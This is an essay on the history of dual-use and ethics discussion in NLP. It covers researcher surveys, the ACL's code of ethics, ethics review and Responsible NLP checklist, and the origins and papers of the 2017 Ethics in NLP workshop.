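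Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people in NLP about dual use. The survey ran online from April to June 2022, and 48 of the 256 participants completed it. Most worked in academia, and nearly all were in Europe or North America. While 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, only 46% thought about it often or always. The most common answer about how they prevented misuse, given by 31.8%, was that they did nothing. Another 22.7% chose tasks they thought less open to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

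As in the 2015 surveys, the people who answered probably care about the subject more than most researchers do, although one who finished wrote, "Please don't ruin science." The share who take no precautions may well be higher among all researchers than among respondents.

Van Miltenburg ran his survey because the ACL's executive board had asked its special interest groups to report on dual use in their areas. In October 2024 he sent it to the group for language generation (the production of text by computer), which had 400 to 500 people on its mailing list. Only 23 answered. They mentioned disinformation, scams, impersonation, the replacement of creative workers and the loss of human contact, among other harms. Van Miltenburg doesn't report how many people mentioned each harm, and counts from so few answers would mean little.

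Two respondents saw no point in asking. One compared the technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink, all of which people can misuse. The other suggested that people who dislike AI need not use it. Van Miltenburg replies that nearly all the harms come from other people's use, which is a good answer because someone who avoids chatbots can still get a convincing scam email.

The survey also shows how hard it is to organize a joint effort. The ACL's board had asked how the group could raise awareness. Several respondents thought the group was too small to act alone, and some suggested that the ACL take the lead.

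### What the ACL did

The ACL had already adopted a code of ethics on 5 March 2020, more than three years after members proposed having one. It chose the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals. Under the code, members should avoid harm and consider whether people will use their work responsibly. Anyone who notices a breach should consider reporting it, and the ACL may then take remedial action.

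The association then began to apply the code to papers. EMNLP's 2020 call for papers was the first from an ACL conference to cite the code. In 2021 the association set up a permanent ethics committee. It named Karën Fort, who had organized the French meetings, as one of three chairs, and Dirk Hovy as a member. The ACL said the committee would address what counts as ethical research "as opposed to e.g., making value judgments", though it is hard to decide what research is ethical without making value judgments.

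Bender pointed out that university ethics boards tend to protect research subjects and pay less attention to harms further downstream, which this review does cover. At NAACL in 2021, the ordinary reviewers flagged 8% of main-track papers for ethical concerns. Across three tracks, 113 papers went to a special committee of 38 reviewers from 22 countries. Thirty of those papers were still being considered for acceptance when the committee's chairs made their recommendations. The chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting 4 on ethical grounds, out of nearly 2,000 submissions. They had papers reviewed even when other problems were likely to get them rejected, because the chairs' main aim was to teach.

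The ACL's *Ethics FAQ* for its 2021 conference likewise warned that papers could be rejected on ethical or legal grounds. According to the ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, about 4% of submissions have received a full ethics review. The recommendations list dual use among the issues to look for. One example review concerns a system that could identify someone, correctly or not, as gay or transgender. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and suggests that the authors promise not to release their model, data or code. But elsewhere the same document limits ethics chairs to problems in how researchers carried out the work, which, read strictly, would exclude most dual use.

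Every author also fills in a checklist from ACL Rolling Review, the service that manages reviewing for ACL conferences. The checklist covers reproducibility, data, human annotators and the use of AI assistants, and one question is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Kaffee and colleagues had proposed asking specifically about surveillance, military use and disinformation, but the checklist has no specific questions on these. Authors must explain a "no", but ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research Checklist* (2024) told them that answering "no" was not grounds for rejection.

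The answers became public in 2025, when the service began attaching them to accepted papers, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers from that conference. They report three main problems in its main track:

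- 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. This figure is hard to interpret, because Jinnath and Zhao count only 223 explanations for a "no" to the risk question, or about 12% of the 1,809 papers. Most of the 53% presumably answered "not applicable".
- 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" to any question were blank or no longer than ten words. Short explanations can be adequate, however. One of Jinnath and Zhao's own examples of an explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words.
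- 15.5% of the checklists contradicted themselves, for instance by denying that the researchers had used or created any data or code and then confirming that they had documented it. The abstract gives 6%, but the higher figure comes with a count of 281 papers.

The contradictions are the clearest sign of carelessness because readers can spot them without judging the research. A "yes" can also be unreliable, since Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations.

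Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum length for explanations and closer scrutiny of answers about risk. The minimum is easy to enforce, but an author who has not thought about the risks can meet it by writing a longer sentence. Scrutiny would probably achieve more, though it would take more of reviewers' time.

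## How did the paper lead to the workshop's call for papers and committee?

Hovy presented the paper in Berlin in August 2016, years before the ACL had an ethics committee or checklist. The best contemporary account of what happened next is a blog post from 12 December by Hal Daumé III, an NLP researcher at the University of Maryland, titled *Should the NLP and ML Communities have a Code of Ethics?* (Daumé, 2016). Daumé wrote that he, Hovy, Margaret Mitchell, Michael Strube and "some others" spent a while after the talk discussing ethics in NLP and a possible code of ethics. He added that a "different subset", which he listed as Hovy, Spruit, Mitchell, Strube, Hanna Wallach and Emily Bender, went on to form the workshop.

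Daumé was writing only four months after the talk, and he was not an organizer, though he later served on the workshop's programme committee. His account is only one sentence long, and he doesn't say who suggested a workshop, so it is good evidence for little more than the names.

An unsigned commenter under the post says they raised the code at "the ACL board meeting" while sitting next to Daumé, but "no one seemed interested", so they "followed up" with the workshop. The commenter was probably Mitchell, since Daumé writes that Mitchell raised the code at the ACL's business meeting. If so, the workshop was partly a response to the ACL's lack of interest in a code.

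### The code Daumé proposed

Daumé pointed out that the ACL had no code of ethics, and neither did the organizations behind NIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. This was unusual, since the ACM, the engineers' association IEEE and the Linguistic Society of America all had codes, and most such societies required members to agree to them.

He therefore drafted one, with 23 points under four headings: responsibility to the public, responsibility in research, responsibility to students and colleagues, and compliance. Under his draft, researchers should be realistic in their claims, minimize the negative consequences of computing systems, obtain informed consent and reject bribery. Under the last point, violations would be inconsistent with membership.

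Daumé acknowledged copying nearly all of this from existing codes. A commenter named Francois objected, fairly, that nothing in it was specific to the ACL or to machine learning. Daumé had explained that codes differ because each field has its own problems, such as those raised by linguists' fieldwork with indigenous people. Yet his draft does not mention training data that under-represents a group, or programs that guess a writer's traits.

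### From conversation to committee

The organizers had to move quickly, because the ACL conference ended on 12 August and ACL's *FINAL JOINT CALL for Workshop Proposals* set a deadline of 30 September for workshops at its 2017 conferences. A proposal needed a description of up to two pages, the organizers' names and a list of reviewers, ideally with at least three quarters already confirmed. The ACL also planned to let people who had attended its recent events vote on the workshops they wanted. It promised decisions by 1 November and scheduled the EACL workshops' first calls for papers for 8 November.

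The organizers do not seem to have published their proposal, and the ACL's copy of the first call has no date. But the workshop was public by 22 November, when the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies (HITS) announced in *EACL Workshop "Ethics in NLP"* (2016) that Strube, who leads its NLP group, would help organize it.

The first call, ACL's *First Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, lists Hovy, Mitchell, Spruit, Strube and Wallach as organizers. Daumé's post and the workshop proceedings also list Bender. She probably joined after the other five wrote the call and before Daumé's post of 12 December.

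In *The Power of Linguistics*, an interview on the Radical AI podcast, Bender recalled that Lesley Carmichael, a linguist at Microsoft, had suggested that the master's programme Bender ran at the University of Washington should cover the subject. Bender first looked for someone else to teach it. She thought of Ryan Calo, who worked on technology and policy at the university's law school, but could not get his attention. In late 2016 she decided she would have to teach it herself and began collecting cases in which language technology had gone wrong. One was Latanya Sweeney's finding that Google searches for African American-sounding names brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record.

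In the slides for their 2020 tutorial, *Integrating Ethics in the NLP curriculum*, Bender, Hovy and Schofield also date Bender's work on ethics to late 2016 and trace it to this course. Calo was on the workshop's programme committee, perhaps at Bender's invitation.

### What the other organizers had worked on

Spruit was the only ethicist among the six organizers. Hovy had studied linguistics before computing, and his master's thesis was about language change in a metropolitan area. He had shown that taggers work less well for younger writers, but also that programs classify text better when given information about the author. According to Hovy's *Curriculum Vitae*, he and Mitchell, who was at Google, published a paper with Adrian Benton at the 2017 conference that hosted the workshop. It used social media posts to predict mental health conditions. Two of the organizers were therefore building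 the kind of classifier that raises a question from Hovy and Spruit's paper, whether a false answer would be worse than none.

Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, had moved into computational social science, which uses large data sets to study society. The 2014 discussion that Hovy and Spruit cite was her talk at a NIPS workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. She organized the talk around data, questions, models and findings. Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* quotes her argument that a large data set may contain smaller ones for which "average-case statistical patterns may not hold". Her argument is close to the reasoning behind exclusion.

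The other discussion they cite, "Strube, 2015", is *It Is Never as Simple as It Seems*, a two-page chapter unrelated to language technology. Its author is a Michael Strube at Washington University in St. Louis, not the organizer of the same name. He describes a research methods class in which two students handed in identical data from an experiment with dice. They admitted making up the numbers, and a university committee recommended that they fail the project, though Strube had wanted them to fail the class.

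Hovy and Spruit probably confused the two men, because Strube of Heidelberg had been discussing ethics in NLP. In the winter of 2013–14 he taught a seminar on the opportunities and dangers of NLP. In the syllabus, *Chancen und Gefahren automatischer Sprachverarbeitung* (Strube, 2014), he asks where the line runs between "cool" and dangerous research, whether NLP researchers are becoming the nuclear physicists of the 21st century, and how free they are when industry and the military have so much influence on funding. His students covered censorship, lie detection, the detection of depression and the anonymization of medical texts.

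The session on censorship included a study of deleted posts on Chinese social media that Hovy and Spruit later cited when they discussed dual use. Hovy gave a talk at Heidelberg University in 2015, so he may well have known about Strube's interest before writing the paper.

### What the call kept and what it changed

The organizers based most of the call's topic list on the paper. Exclusion, overgeneralization, exposure and dual use appear in both by name and in the same order. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since Hovy and Spruit were both on the committee.

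| Topic | Paper, 2016 | Call, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Demographic bias in data; bias confirmation | "Bias in NLP models" heads the list, with reporting bias and implicit bias as examples |
| Exclusion | Systems work worse for groups that are scarce in the data | "Exclusion and inclusion", covering beliefs as well as groups, and how and when to include stakeholders |
| Overgeneralization | False guesses about people's traits | False classifications in several tasks, including some that are not about people's traits |
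| Exposure | Too much or too little research on a topic, group or language | Over- or under-representation of languages or groups |
| Dual use | Harmful uses of a technique; military funding | Positive and negative sides of applications; ties between research, government and industry |
| Privacy | Set aside as not specific to NLP | A topic of its own, with the longest set of examples |
| Accountability and transparency | Not discussed | One of the opening questions |

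Some topics kept their names but changed in meaning. In the paper, overgeneralization concerned guesses about people. The call also applies the term to tasks such as knowledge base population, in which a program fills a database with facts extracted from text. A program that records the wrong headquarters for a company has made a false classification, but it has not assigned anyone to a group. This broader use makes overgeneralization hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

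Exposure became narrower. Hovy and Spruit used the term to mean research attention, but "representation" could equally refer to the contents of a data set, which makes the topic overlap with exclusion. Bias confirmation was no longer a separate concept, but the new heading on bias was broad enough to cover it and much else, including reporting bias, which arises because people tend to mention what is unusual. They write about green bananas more readily than yellow ones, so a program that learned only from text could wrongly learn that bananas are usually green.

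The additions may reflect the organizers' own interests, though no document records who wrote which line. The strongest link is between privacy and Strube. One of the call's examples is the anonymization of biomedical documents, which his seminar had covered. Another is teaching the public how much industry and government may know about them. On the day of the workshop, HITS's *The Dark Side of Natural Language Processing* (2017) quoted him saying that "very few people know how well we can analyze unstructured data". The call's reference to government and industry could also come from him, but Hovy and Spruit had already written about military funding.

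Wallach is the obvious candidate for having added accountability and transparency, since she had spoken at a workshop on those topics in 2014. That link is weaker, because Daumé's post describes a surge of interest in fairness, accountability and transparency at the time, so any of the organizers could have thought of adding those two topics.

Hovy and Spruit had wanted practitioners to lead the debate, but the workshop's organizers invited papers from researchers in the humanities, social sciences, public policy and law as well as people in NLP. They excluded general academic ethics, such as conflicts of interest, unless NLP technology could help with the problem, so much of Daumé's draft code would have fallen outside the workshop's scope.

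In ACL's *Second call for Paper*, the organizers moved the deadline from 16 to 25 January 2017 and left the topics unchanged. Workshops often extend their deadlines, so the extension is poor evidence that this one was short of submissions.

### What people submitted

More than 150 people served on the programme committee. If each had reviewed two papers and each paper had received three reviews, as the ACL advised, they could have handled about 100 submissions. The organizers accepted 13, four as talks, eight as posters and one as a demonstration. The large committee may have been useful mainly for involving people in the subject.

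The day began with talks by Graeme Hirst, who worked on language technology for disabled users, and Joanna Bryson, who worked on AI ethics. Quirine Eijkman, a researcher on security and human rights, and Jason Baldridge, chief scientist of the company People Pattern, spoke later. The four contributed talks formed two sessions, one on gender and one on data and design, each with a discussant from outside the authors' fields. Bloomberg, Google (Mitchell's employer) and HITS (Strube's employer) sponsored the workshop.

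The abstracts in Hovy, Spruit and colleagues (2017), *Proceedings of the First ACL Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, show which of the call's topics each paper fits. Several papers fit more than one, so the counts by topic are approximate.

| Topic in the call | Papers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in NLP models | 2 | Stereotypes in a data set; fairness in automated test scoring |
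| Exclusion and inclusion | 2 | Accuracy of video captions; including the goals of people a system affects |
| Overgeneralization | 2 | Gender as a research variable; gender and writing style in novels |
| Exposure | 0 | – |
| Dual use | 0 | – |
| Privacy protection | 4 | European data protection law; clinical records; health research on social media; researchers' handling of web data |
| Other | 3 | Review boards and good practice; a checklist for text generation; competitions between research teams |

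Privacy attracted the most papers. Researchers had practical reasons to write about it, since the European Union had just adopted its General Data Protection Regulation and anyone working with medical records already faced strict rules. No paper took exposure or dual use as its main subject, though the organizers' introduction to the volume lists dual use and underrepresentation among the issues that submissions addressed. Exposure and dual use are harder to study than the accuracy of captions, because a researcher would have to measure the attention of a whole field, or misuse that had not happened yet. With only 13 papers, though, the lack of any mainly about these two topics could easily be chance.

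The three papers outside the named topics were about how to conduct research. One proposed an ethics review board and another an ethics checklist, and the ACL later introduced both in some form. The third discussed competitions in which teams try to solve the same task. Its topic was close to the general academic ethics that the call had excluded, so the organizers evidently did not apply that exclusion strictly.

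Three of the papers tested the agenda's concepts on data.

*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) compared the accuracy of captions for men and women and for speakers of five English dialects. Tatman used videos from the "accent tag challenge", in which people say where they are from and demonstrate their accents. The captions were less accurate for women and for speakers from Scotland. Earlier evidence of exclusion came from written text, and this study added evidence from speech. It also avoided a weakness of the 2015 study of AAVE spellings, because the speakers identified their own backgrounds. But people record such videos at home with different equipment, and differences in sound quality could explain some of the gap in accuracy.

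In *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For*, Corina Koolen and Andreas van Cranenburgh studied two collections of Dutch literary novels. Earlier research had found that programs could predict an author's gender from text fairly accurately, but it is hard to know what such a program has learned. If most of the romances in a collection are by women and most of the thrillers are by men, a program that recognizes genre will appear to recognize gender. Koolen and van Cranenburgh analysed the novels by counting words in psychological categories, grouping words into topics and training classifiers. Their results showed that researchers need to control for such differences between the books.

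Even if the model is right about nearly every author, the researcher may still draw a false conclusion about how women write. This differs from what Hovy and Spruit called overgeneralization, which was a worry about a model's false answers. None of their four technical remedies would prevent the researcher's mistake.

Rachel Rudinger, Chandler May and Benjamin Van Durme examined the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*. Developers use this corpus to train programs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers created the data by reading a description of a scene and writing new sentences of each kind. A worker who has to invent details may fall back on stereotypes.

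The researchers looked for this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Suppose "woman" appears in 10% of the descriptions and "nurse" in 1% of the workers' sentences. By chance, they would occur together in 0.1% of the pairs. If they occur together in 0.4%, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is 2. Using this measure and individual examples, Rudinger and her colleagues showed that the method of collecting sentences tends to amplify stereotypes.

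A high PMI does not prove that a program trained on the corpus will repeat the stereotype, and the measure can exaggerate the importance of rare words. But the study identified a source of harm that the 2016 paper had missed. The workers introduced the stereotypes while following the instructions, so balancing the data by the authors' age or ethnicity might not remove them. Four years later, Hovy and Prabhumoye treated annotation as a separate source of bias.

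The organizers did not change their agenda in response to any of this. ACL's *Second Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing* repeats the list of topics word for word, including exposure and dual use, for the workshop planned for New Orleans in June 2018. The organizers did specify that they wanted philosophers and lawyers among the invited speakers, and ethicists and industry practitioners on the panels. The committee had shrunk to Hovy, Mitchell, Spruit and Strube, the four people listed in the 2017 programme to open and close the day in Valencia.
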